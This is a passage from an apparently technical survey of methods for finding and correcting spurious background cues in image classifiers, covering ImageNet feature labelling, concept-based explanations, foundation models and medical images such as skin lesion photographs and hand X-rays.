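Bykov and colleagues tried a cruder correction that needs no vector. They used DenseNet-161, a network trained on ImageNet, as a fixed source of features and trained only a new last layer for Caltech-256, a dataset of 256 kinds of object. Before training, they ranked the features by sensitivity to Chinese watermarks and left out the most sensitive ones. Leaving out 0.5% considerably reduced the new classifier's dependence on watermarks, and leaving out up to 10% made no significant difference to its accuracy. This method takes little effort and is hard to get wrong, but it works only for a cue that someone has already found and can paste onto pictures, which is easy with a watermark but not with an upper body above a pair of swimming trunks.

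## Ranking ImageNet features and asking people which are background

Heatmap clustering groups pictures, but an analyst must still work out what the pictures in each group share. The main alternative starts from the network's internal features. Researchers find the features that matter most for a class across all its images, show people the pictures that activate each feature most strongly, and ask whether the feature is part of the object. Two teams have done this for ImageNet, using different methods to rank the features.

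### Ranking neurons by average contribution

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined ResNet-50's last layer before the outputs. This layer has 2,048 neurons, and each class output is a weighted sum of their values plus a bias. They chose a robust version of the network, meaning one also trained on pictures with small changes designed to fool it. Single neurons in robust networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.

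To rank the neurons for class $i$, they took all training images that the network assigns to the class and calculated

$$I_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\bar{r}_j$$

where $\bar{r}_j$ is the average value of neuron $j$ over these images and $w_{ij}$ is its weight in the class output. This is the neuron's average contribution to the output, or its average LRP score in this layer if one ignores the bias. They kept the top five neurons for each class. Earlier work had ranked neurons by how well they predict the network's mistakes, but a cue that gives right answers throughout the dataset would escape that ranking.

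The study covered 232 classes, chosen from those with the highest and lowest accuracy, for a total of 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, judged each pair, and 205 workers took part in all. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of its activation, and copies of the images altered to activate it more. They decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as spurious if most of the five workers chose a separate object or the background, and 160 features in 93 classes met this test.

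In a trial run, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious because a dog without visible limbs is still a dog. The final version of the question instead asked whether the feature is part of the object.

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes, with five features per class. Workers marked 630 of the 5,000 features as spurious. These features came from 357 classes, and in 15 of those classes workers marked all five as spurious.

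### Looking for what varies within a class

Ranking cues by their average contribution has the same weakness as averaging heatmaps, because a cue that contributes a lot in a few images can rank below one that contributes a little in all of them. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for directions in which the images of a class differ from one another.

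They start from the same contributions, $\psi_j(x) = w_{kj}\,r_j(x)$ for class $k$ and image $x$, and apply principal component analysis to them, one class at a time. This standard technique finds the direction $v_1$ along which the images vary most, then the direction $v_2$ at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Component $l$ contributes

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\; v_l^\top\big(\psi(x) - \bar{\psi}\big)$$

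to the class output, where $\bar\psi$ is the average over the training images of the class. The output is the sum of all $\alpha_l(x)$ plus a constant.

Suppose four photographs of hummingbirds excite three neurons, and one of the photographs shows a bird feeder:

| Photographs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three without a feeder | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| One with a feeder | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
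| Average | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 |

Neuron 1 ranks first by average, although its value is unrelated to the feeder. The first principal component is the direction in which neurons 2 and 3 rise together. It contributes +3 to the output for the photograph with the feeder and −1 to the output for each of the others, which accounts for all of each photograph's difference from the average output of 8.

This method misses a cue that is equally strong in every picture, because the cue doesn't vary and so becomes part of the constant. Ranking by average could still detect it. Heatmap clustering has a similar problem with the water in the boat photographs.

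Neuhaus and colleagues computed the 128 components with the most variance for each class, again in a robust ResNet-50. For each component, they started from a plain grey picture and changed its pixels to raise $\alpha_l$. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. For "hummingbird", one of these pictures shows a feeder and no bird, which strongly suggests that the feeder alone can produce the label. Neuhaus and colleagues call such a feature harmful.

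One machine learning researcher spent about 45 seconds on each of the 1,000 classes and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked these and removed the doubtful ones, leaving 322 in 233 classes. The second check guards against false alarms, but nobody rechecked the components that the first person had not marked.

### Adding noise to the background

A label from a person says what a feature shows, but not how much a network depends on it. Singla and Feizi tested this by adding noise to the region where a feature is active:

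$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $m$ is the feature's heatmap scaled from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. They set σ to 0.25, which leaves the picture recognisable. They chose to add noise rather than black out the region because standard networks have not trained on pictures with black patches.

The clearest case is "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95% of the drakes. Noise on the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by 42 or 46 percentage points, depending on the feature. Noise on the bird lowered it by at most 5 points. For the titi, a South American monkey, noise on the tree branches lowered accuracy by 31 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some feature of the object.

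Part of this difference arises because backgrounds are usually larger than objects and so receive more noise. Singla and Feizi repeated the test for several classes with more noise on the object, so that the total amounts were similar. For "drake", the drop in accuracy from noise on the bird rose to 17 points, still well below the drop from noise on the water. But for the jacamar, a tropical bird, it rose from zero to 38 points, against 22 for the spurious feature. Coucals and house finches show the same reversal. Singla and Feizi report similar trends after the adjustment, which is true of most of the classes they show but not of these three. The count of 34 classes is therefore probably too high.

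The features came from a robust network and the accuracy drops came from a standard one, so the cues transfer between networks to some extent. Singla and Feizi also compared four standard networks and found that adding noise to spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as adding noise to objects. Singla and colleagues later pointed out flaws in that comparison. The two accuracy figures came from different sets of images, and the spurious and object regions could overlap.

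Their revised test uses the same images for both and treats everything outside the object as background. It also allows for the fact that some networks tolerate any noise better than others. With $a_C$ for the accuracy when the noise is on the background and $a_S$ when it is on the object, they calculate

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}, \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}$$

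The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so a network that depends only on the object can reach 1. Across 42 networks, the average was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

### Photographs with the cue and no object

Adding noise shows whether a network needs the background, but not whether the background alone is enough for it to predict the class. To test that, Neuhaus and colleagues searched OpenImages, a collection of nine million photographs, for pictures that strongly activate a spurious component but don't show the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such photographs for each of 100 classes.

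The networks classified feeders without birds as "hummingbird", eucalyptus and other plants without an animal as "koala", and graffiti on things other than freight cars as "freight car". Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still predicted "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class and would have been correct.

The networks had hardly learned the object for "puck". The puck in an ice hockey photograph is tiny or invisible, and 100% of the pictures with players but no puck got the label. For "quill", the cue was handwriting, and a ConvNeXt-L network labelled 71% of the handwriting pictures "quill" (76% according to a caption in the same paper).

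These rates are higher than they would be for random pictures of the cue, because a photograph entered the dataset only if at least two of four networks had already given it the wrong label. Neuhaus and colleagues also ran a small test without this filter, which is more informative about the typical rate. They collected ten pictures each of feeders, canal-side buildings and American flags. Their robust network labelled 6 of the feeders "hummingbird", 8 of the buildings "gondola" and 7 of the flags "flagpole".

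To compare networks, they measured how well the score for the class separates real test photographs of the class from photographs with only the cue. The AUC should be 1, since only the test photographs show the object. Averaged over the 100 classes, it was:

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
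| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| EVA-G | A mix of large datasets, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 |

The cues transferred to every network in the comparison, though more weakly to those with more training data. Some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders, are among the roughly 21,000 classes in ImageNet-21k, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish flags from flagpoles and bird feeders from hummingbirds. A network can have a high AUC for a class and still mislabel most images of a cue. The ConvNeXt-L that labelled most of the handwriting images "quill" had an AUC of 0.93 for that class, because it was slightly more confident about real quills.

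Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) also found in *Spuriosity Rankings* that networks have these biases in common. They sorted each class's images by how strongly the spurious features were active and measured the accuracy gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked images. The per-class gaps were highly correlated across 89 models.

Transformers did worse in the tests with noise but not in those with cue-only photographs (ViT-B is a transformer and ConvNeXt-L is not). A network's training may matter more than its architecture. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed one patch at a time from ImageNet pictures and found that networks with the same architecture relied on spurious cues to very different degrees depending on their training.

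Neuhaus and colleagues also propose SpuFix, a correction that subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class output when that contribution is positive. In the example above, the output for the photograph with the feeder drops from 11 to 8 and the others stay at 7. SpuFix needs no retraining and affects one class at a time, so written characters could stop counting toward "carton" and still count toward "web site". The projection by Anders and colleagues doesn't allow this. SpuFix raised the robust network's mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. For a ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet alone, Neuhaus and colleagues had to transfer the components from the robust network, and the AUC rose only from 0.803 to 0.819.

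### Comparison with heatmap clustering

The three methods can give different answers for the same class. For "mountain bike", SpRAy found a border around the photographs, the component analysis found the forest, and the ranking by average found nothing spurious. The networks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results are consistent with how the methods work. SpRAy is best at finding cues with a fixed position, such as a border, while a neuron in the last layer responds to a forest wherever it is in the picture.

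Labelling features is also easier than interpreting clusters, which Anders and colleagues had to do by hand for 103 classes. The question is the same every time, so an analyst can give it to strangers or get through a class in under a minute. The time needed still varies a lot. Singla and Feizi paid ten cents per judgement, at an average of eight dollars an hour, which implies 45 seconds each. At that pace, the 25,000 judgements for all thousand classes would take over 300 hours, compared with about 13 hours for the first pass by Neuhaus and colleagues.

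A fixed question covers only the features on the list. For 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, the Maryland workers had found no spurious feature. The top five neurons also often respond to much the same thing. For "groom", four of the five responded to nearly the same images, yet workers marked three of these neurons as spurious and the fourth as part of the object. Principal components are at right angles to each other, so they overlap less. The component analysis found the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees as three separate cues.

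Both methods have trouble with features that respond to several things. The "feeder" component of "hummingbird" also responds to red flowers, and many of the pictures it retrieved from OpenImages showed flowers but no feeder. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, a heatmap covers both a cougar and the wires of its cage, and only the altered picture shows that the neuron responds to wires. Workers seem to have rarely used these altered pictures. When explaining their answers, they mentioned the highlighted regions more than 1,200 times and the amplified ones 29 times.

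Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the class, even when the feature is pure. One neuron that responds to mountains is spurious for "alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski", but essential for "volcano" and "valley". People therefore have to label pairs of a class and a feature instead of making a single list of bad features. Neither method can show cues that have no location in the picture, such as a person's apparent gender.

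### Vision-language models and automatic labelling

More recent studies look at vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human labellers with the language model GPT-4 and an object detector. GPT-4 proposes objects that often appear near the target, and the detector ranks photographs by how clearly they show each object. For every ranking, the vision-language model is then asked whether the target is in each of the top 50 and bottom 50 photographs.

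On the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, Qwen3.5, a small open model from February 2026, recognised 97.0% of the objects when the strongest cue was present and 83.3% when it was absent. In photographs without the object, it wrongly answered yes 18.8% of the time with the cue and 1.9% without it. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, wrongly answered yes less often, 5.2% of the time with the cue and 0.2% without it. Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the largest gap for each class, which somewhat exaggerates the average effect, but they also found that the gaps were larger than those from random rankings.

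On the Spurious ImageNet photographs themselves, three older vision-language models wrongly answered yes for 10% to 13% of pictures with the cue. This is far below the rates for "quill" and "puck", but an ImageNet classifier has to pick one of a thousand labels, while a vision-language model can answer no. Telling the models to ignore misleading backgrounds made the results worse, and LLaVA's rate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%.

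The Tübingen group returned to clustering for these models, this time grouping photographs that cause errors. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched billions of web images for pictures in which a model reports an object that isn't there, and kept those where similar pictures had the same effect. It found over 19,000 clusters for 380 objects and three models. Some are easy to understand, such as waterfalls for "dam", but others, such as beads for "leopard", are not. DASH used an object detector to check that the object was absent, but a human check of 3,800 pictures found it in 5.2% of them. The images also caused errors in models not used in the search, but less often, at 18% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 11% for Llama 3.2.

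Sparse autoencoders are small networks that address the problem of mixed features. They rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once, so each feature is more likely to stand for one thing. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses them to correct a model's reliance on a known cue. It splits the training images by whether they contain the cue, picks the features that are more active on images with the cue, and sets those features to zero. This requires someone to have already found the cue and labelled which images contain it.

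Two studies trace how internal features feed into each other and into the output. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) recovered the critical cues in seven ImageNet classes with known problems, including the graffiti on freight cars, and reduced the network's reliance on them with little loss of accuracy. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) needs no human labeller. Its method flags a feature as spurious if the network relies on it for a class but the two would rarely occur together in unbiased data, which the method estimates from the relations between concepts inside the network. If those relations carry the same bias as the training data, the method could miss the cue. Its two ImageNet examples are "freight car" and "hummingbird", which people had already labelled in 2022.

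## Grouping predictions by the concepts they use

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction, but not which features the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer et al., 2022) demonstrates this with a network that estimates age from faces. The heatmaps of three photographs all highlight the eyes, but the network put one person in the age group 3 to 7 because of large irises and round eyes, another in 25 to 32 because more of the white of the eye was visible, and a third in 60 and over because of heavy wrinkles. If such heatmaps came from a single class, SpRAy would probably group them together, since it compares only where the scores lie.

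Scores for the channels of a deeper layer contain the missing information and don't depend on where a cue appears in the image. Concept relevance propagation builds on these scores by giving each channel its own heatmap, and prototypical concept-based explanations use the scores to describe the typical predictions of a class.

### One heatmap per channel

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) is LRP with a filter. On the way down from the output, it keeps the scores of the chosen channels in one layer, sets all others in that layer to zero and then continues to the pixels:

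$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, \delta_j R_j$$

This is the LRP formula with one added factor, $\delta_j$, which is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise.

In the small network with a horse pixel and a tag pixel, hidden neuron A had a score of 8 and neuron B a score of 2. Treating each neuron as a channel gives two heatmaps, which add up to the original one:

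| Channel kept | Horse pixel | Tag pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The totals for the single channels, (8, 2), are the vector that describes this prediction.

Researchers usually find out what a channel responds to by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead pick the images in which the channel contributed most to the prediction, which can lead to a different description. In a VGG-16 network, for example, several channels contributed to the label "safe" by responding to a watermark. The images that activated these channels most suggested that they detect white strokes, while the images in which they contributed most showed written characters.

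The team then set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another. They concluded that the watermark helped the network recognise this safe but wasn't decisive. They also looked for other classes that use one of the channels, and found similar watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers.

In a user study, 125 people recruited online judged whether a thick black border around a picture had affected a classifier's prediction. Each person saw explanations from one of five methods. With CRP and its example images, people recognised 89.1% of the cases in which the border had an effect and 72.6% of those in which it hadn't. Grad-CAM came second with 74.9% and 52.6%. With integrated gradients, people did little better than guessing, at 53.7% and 49.7%, yet reported the highest confidence. CRP's explanations got the lowest ratings for clarity.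 Because the participants knew which artefact to look for, the study shows that CRP helps people check for an artefact they already suspect, but doesn't show that it helps them discover one they don't.

### Typical predictions of a class

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, use the channel vectors to find groups of similar predictions. They call their method prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). For every training image of a class, they compute the vector $\nu$ of channel scores and scale it so that the absolute values add up to 1. They then fit a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the vectors as several clouds of points, each densest at its centre:

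$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i(\nu), \qquad p_i(\nu) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}\det(\Sigma_i)^{1/2}}\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}(\nu-\mu_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} (\nu-\mu_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of channels, $\lambda_i$ is the share of cloud $i$ in the mixture, $\mu_i$ is its centre, and $\Sigma_i$ is its covariance matrix, which describes how much each channel varies and which channels vary together. Each centre is a prototype, a typical prediction for the class. Since a centre is a list of numbers, the team illustrates it with the nearest training image.

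A new prediction belongs to the cloud with the highest density $p_i(\nu)$ at its position. The logarithm of $p(\nu)$ measures how usual the prediction is for the class. The difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows which channels the network used more or less than it typically does.

Suppose a network recognises flamingos in two ways, and consider only the channels for red plumage and for water:

| | Red | Water |
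|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1, close-up | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Prototype 2, standing in water | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| New prediction | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose both clouds have a standard deviation of 0.05 for red and 0.1 for water, and that red and water are uncorrelated. The exponent then contains the sum of the squared differences, each measured in standard deviations. This sum is (−0.1/0.05)² + (0.2/0.1)² = 8 for prototype 2 and 36 + 16 = 52 for prototype 1, so the prediction belongs to prototype 2. The network used water more and red less than is typical for prototype 2, so the prediction's density is only $e^{-8/2}$, or about 1/55, of the density at the centre, where the most typical prediction lies.

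The covariance can change this result considerably. If the flamingos with more water around them usually had less red, with a correlation of −0.8, the result would fall from 8 to 4.4 and the prediction would be fairly ordinary. With a correlation of +0.8, it would rise to 40.

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether LRP channel scores group predictions better than average activations do. They mixed images from eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and fitted eight prototypes. They then measured how often a held-out image matched the right prototype. With LRP scores, the match was right 56% of the time for VGG-16, 67% for ResNet-18 and 71% for EfficientNet-B0. With average activations, it was right 25%, 42% and 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Part of this advantage may arise because LRP starts from the output for one class, so its scores also reflect which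 class is being explained.

The user has to choose the number of prototypes. SpRAy offers the eigengap as a guide for this kind of choice. Using more prototypes separates finer strategies. For example, a single prototype for the "fireboat" class shows boats spraying water, and using two gives boats that aren't spraying their own prototype. However, with more prototypes, each fit also changes more when it is repeated on a different part of the data.

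### Watermarks, fences and blurred pictures

On ImageNet, some prototypes revealed cues and others revealed errors in the dataset:

| Class | What the network used, or what the images showed |
|---|---|
| Carton | A Chinese watermark; cats sitting in the carton |
| Bucket | Cats |
| White wolf | Fences |
| Tennis ball | Dogs |
| Milk can, Windsor tie, red-breasted merganser | Blur from low-resolution photographs |
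| Pickelhaube (a spiked helmet) | The uniform, in pictures with the head cut off |
| Tiger cat | Tigers with the wrong label |
| Lacewing | Leopard lacewing butterflies, a different insect |

When the team fitted a single prototype for "carton", the watermark was its most characteristic concept, so it was part of how the network normally recognised cartons. The cats formed a cluster far from this prototype and got their own only when the team fitted more than one. An analyst who had looked only at unusual predictions would have found the cats but missed the watermark, much as they would have missed the water in the boat photographs.

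Dreyer and colleagues attribute the headless soldiers to random cropping, a routine step in preparing training images, which makes them similar to the padded border of the aeroplane pictures. For the fences, dogs and cats, the evidence is channel scores and example images. The team didn't edit these cues out of the photographs, so it is unclear how many labels depend on them.

Blur would be hard to find in ordinary heatmaps because it affects the whole picture, whereas a single channel can respond to it anywhere.

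### Recognising unusual predictions

A classifier assigns one of its labels to any picture, including pictures unlike anything in its training data. PCX can flag these because their channel vectors should lie far from every prototype of the predicted class. Dreyer and colleagues trained networks on CUB-200 (photographs of 200 kinds of birds) and on CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of objects), and used ready-made networks for ImageNet. They then mixed in images from unrelated datasets of rooms, textures and other subjects. The table gives the AUC in percent, averaged over three networks and four outside datasets:

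| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy (combines all class outputs) | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis (distance between activations) | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
| PCX with plain distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| PCX with Gaussians | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

PCX was best on the bird dataset and slightly behind the energy method on the other two datasets. The energy method's low average on birds is mostly due to one network, EfficientNet-B0. On the other two networks, it averaged about 96, still below PCX at over 98. The ImageNet test covered only 50 of the thousand classes. In all these tests, PCX used one prototype per class, so the results don't show whether several would help.

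Estimating the covariances takes many images. A covariance matrix for 512 channels has 131,328 different entries, while CUB-200 provides about 30 training photographs per class. Dreyer and colleagues list the resulting instability as a limitation. It did little harm on CUB-200, but the plain distance, which needs no covariances, did nearly as well there.

A good score on this task doesn't mean that PCX detects background cues equally well, because a picture that shares a common cue with the training images will look typical. In one reported example, the network labeled a blurry picture from an outside dataset "Windsor tie", and PCX didn't flag it because one prototype of that class relies on blur. Comparing the picture with that prototype did reveal the flaw in the network.

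Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025), in *Unpacking "Baby"*, look for unusual groups of images within a class. They cluster the images by their activations, then build mosaics of four pictures from two of the clusters and compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for each mosaic. A cluster's dominance is its share of the total heatmap score, averaged over 25 mosaics. If the pictures from one cluster score 30 and 40 in a mosaic and those from the other score 10 and 20, the first cluster's share is 70%. Comparing all pairs of clusters gives a ranking. Clusters with low dominance tended to have far fewer counterparts in the training data, so the ranking can point to kinds of pictures that were rare in training, but a person still has to find out what distinguishes them.

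### Models trained without labels

Many developers now train a small classifier on the output of a foundation model instead of training a whole classifier from scratch. A foundation model is a large model that learned from pictures without task labels. A cue that it relies on can affect every classifier built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* examines four such models: CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images.

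These models turn a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi_1(x), \Phi_2(x), \dots$ instead of class scores. Two pictures count as similar if multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products gives a high value. An extension of LRP called BiLRP divides this value among pairs of places, one in each picture:

$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

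The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every pixel score of the first picture by every pixel score of the second. Suppose two photographs of garbage trucks have the lists (3, 1) and (2, 2), where the first number comes entirely from a logo and the second from the truck. Their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. The two logos contribute 6 of this and the two trucks 2.

CLIP did rely on such a logo, and a classifier built on it lost accuracy when every truck picture contained one. The classifier's errors on these pictures confirmed that the logo was the cause, since 55.1% of them were trucks of other kinds labelled "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other models. Removing the five channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text restored the lost accuracy on the logo pictures without lowering it on the originals. Removing twenty channels left accuracy at 81.2% on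 both sets of pictures, below the original level.

For photographs of fish, CLIP relied on the face of the person holding the fish, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the person's body. After the photographs were rebalanced so that a person's presence no longer helped predict the kind of fish, accuracy on those with people fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins. SimCLR did just as badly on photographs without people, at 78.4%, so its drop is weak evidence that it relied on people. The types of error are stronger evidence, because more than 70% of the errors with these two models were labels from the six fish classes that most often include people, compared with 55.4% for an ordinary network trained with labels.

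The BiLRP results come from individual pairs of images. To examine the whole dataset, the study coloured t-SNE maps of the models' outputs by whether a logo or a person was present, which requires already knowing the cue. In two other experiments, it summarised explanations across many images.

One of these used chest X-rays and a classifier built on PubMedCLIP to detect COVID-19. The classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images from the more varied of its two data sources, though there were only 25 such images, of which it flagged 10. The average heatmap of each group of X-rays showed that the classifier relied on text and other marks, and that features in the upper right corner counted as evidence against the disease.

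The other experiment used a simple detector of product defects, which measured how much the pixels of a product photograph differ from those of the most similar photographs of intact products. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, but some of the score was scattered over the background. The study therefore rewrote each picture as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and assigned the scores to these patterns. The fine patterns, which were mostly noise, accounted for a considerable part of the score on average across all defective test images.

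As a result, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26% when the study switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such noise. The F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring all pictures before training and use kept the F1 score at 0.93 after the switch. The score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 without blurring and reached 0.96 with it.

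The study describes its findings as the first of their kind for models trained without labels, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found such behaviour, at least in some cases, in every anomaly detector it examined. The results on foundation models are newer. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) concludes from these and similar results that neither larger models nor training without labels solves the problem by itself.

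### Channels with several meanings

Grouping by channels works best if each channel represents one concept, but many channels respond to several. The channel that responded to watermarks on safes and whistles also responded to puma whiskers and spider webs. Achtibat and colleagues warn that deleting the channel could harm the classes that use it legitimately. In the PCX analysis of "carton", one channel seemed to detect spider webs, but Dreyer and colleagues think it probably also responds to the print on the boxes and the watermark.

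If so, a carton with printed text and a carton with a watermark get the same high score on this channel. The channel's heatmap can help tell them apart, since it shows whether the score comes from the side of the box or from the whole picture, but someone has to inspect it.

A concept can also be spread over several channels. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that respond to buttons and keys. For a remote control, the two channels for round buttons counted in favour of the label and the one for keyboard layouts counted against it. For a laptop, nearly the opposite was true. Grouping these channels by their activations would have merged them, even though the network uses them to tell the two classes apart.

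The mixture of Gaussians can group predictions without names for the channels, but people need those names to decide whether a group reflects a fault. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that their names, such as "red spot" and "black eyes", reflect their subjective understanding of the example images. Whether the watermark channels seemed to detect "white strokes" or "written characters" depended on how they chose the examples.

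Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, leave the naming to another model. For each neuron, their method collects about 30 images that activate it strongly, crops them to the relevant part and passes them to a foundation model such as CLIP. The average of the results is a vector $\vartheta$ that represents the neuron. CLIP can also turn a phrase into a vector of the same kind, so a user can search for the neuron that best matches, say, "watermark":

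$$\vartheta^* = \arg\max_{\vartheta}\,\big[\, s(\vartheta_{\text{phrase}}, \vartheta) - s(\vartheta_{\text{empty}}, \vartheta) \,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Subtracting the similarity to an empty phrase removes what all descriptions have in common. If the user lists valid and spurious concepts, the method sorts the neurons into those that match a valid concept, a spurious one or neither. The last group is useful because it can contain cues that nobody thought to list. The study reports that the method finds neurons tied to spurious correlations, along with the training images behind them, without a person inspecting each neuron.

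However, averaging can hide a second meaning. Suppose half of a neuron's images show whiskers, with the CLIP vector (1, 0), and half show watermarks, with (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and its similarity to either concept is only 0.71. A third concept whose vector points in the direction (1, 1) would match perfectly, although none of the images show it. The study provides a measure of how many meanings a neuron has, which can help identify neurons where this may happen.

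CLIP's own biases could also affect the names. It responds strongly to text in pictures, so it may overstate the role of text when an image happens to contain some.

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks. CRP wasn't yet available for vision transformers when SemanticLens appeared, so the study used coarser activation maps for them. *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers* (Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate method for these models.

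Some cues may not appear in channel scores. Bender and colleagues point out that attribution methods can miss a model's sensitivity to an object's size or position and to a picture's colour profile, and cannot highlight absent features. PCX partly solves the last problem, because comparing a prediction with its prototype shows which concepts the network would normally have used.

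## Skin lesions, X-rays and brain scans

Medical images can contain objects that doctors put there, such as a plaster next to a mole, a ruler beside a growth or a metal letter marking the left side of an X-ray. If an object appears more often with one diagnosis than with others, a classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of that diagnosis.

### Plasters beside harmless moles

ISIC 2019 is a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. Coloured plasters appear only in its largest class, melanocytic nevus (an ordinary mole). A network that treats a plaster as evidence for a mole could miss a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) with a plaster next to it.

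Anders and colleagues trained VGG-16 on these photographs to 82.15% accuracy on a held-out tenth. They labelled which photographs contained plasters and computed a concept activation vector for plasters. Adding this vector to the activations at layer 10 lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of the mole class from 0.51 to 0.94, so the vector does push predictions towards "mole". Projecting it out again brought the probabilities almost back to their original values, but as with the stoles, this was bound to happen.

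The heatmaps of unaltered photographs are better evidence. With the projection at layer 10, the score on the plasters fell and the score on the moles rose. At layer 4, the vector also captured parts of the moles, so the projection sometimes suppressed evidence that the network should use. The team showed this on three photographs and didn't measure how many diagnoses changed.

### Pasting real cues into other images

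Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, measured how much such cues affect accuracy by cutting them out of some images and pasting them into others. To find the outline of a plaster automatically, they start LRP from the concept activation vector $h$ instead of the class output. Neuron $i$ of the layer, with activation $a_i$, gets the score

$$R_i = a_i h_i$$

These scores add up to $a \cdot h$, which measures how strongly the image shows the cue. LRP passes them down to the pixels, and a threshold turns the resulting heatmap into a mask.

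The team also studied 12,611 X-rays of children's hands labeled with bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is. Radiologists had placed a lead "L" next to many of the hands. Because all hands in the dataset are scaled to a similar size, the letter looks larger beside a younger child's hand, and a network can estimate age from the letter's size. The team found this cue by looking at what individual channels respond to. Clustering the explanations revealed the plasters but produced no cluster for the letter.

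The table shows accuracy in percent before and after a correction with a gradient penalty on the masked region, the method that Schramowski and colleagues used for the leaves:

| Cue | Network | Original images | Cue pasted in | Original, corrected | Pasted in, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | VGG-16 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Plaster | ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 76.8 | 83.4 | 77.1 |
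| Plaster | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 84.6 | 80.1 |
| Letter "L" | VGG-16 | 78.6 | 62.2 | 78.5 | 65.7 |
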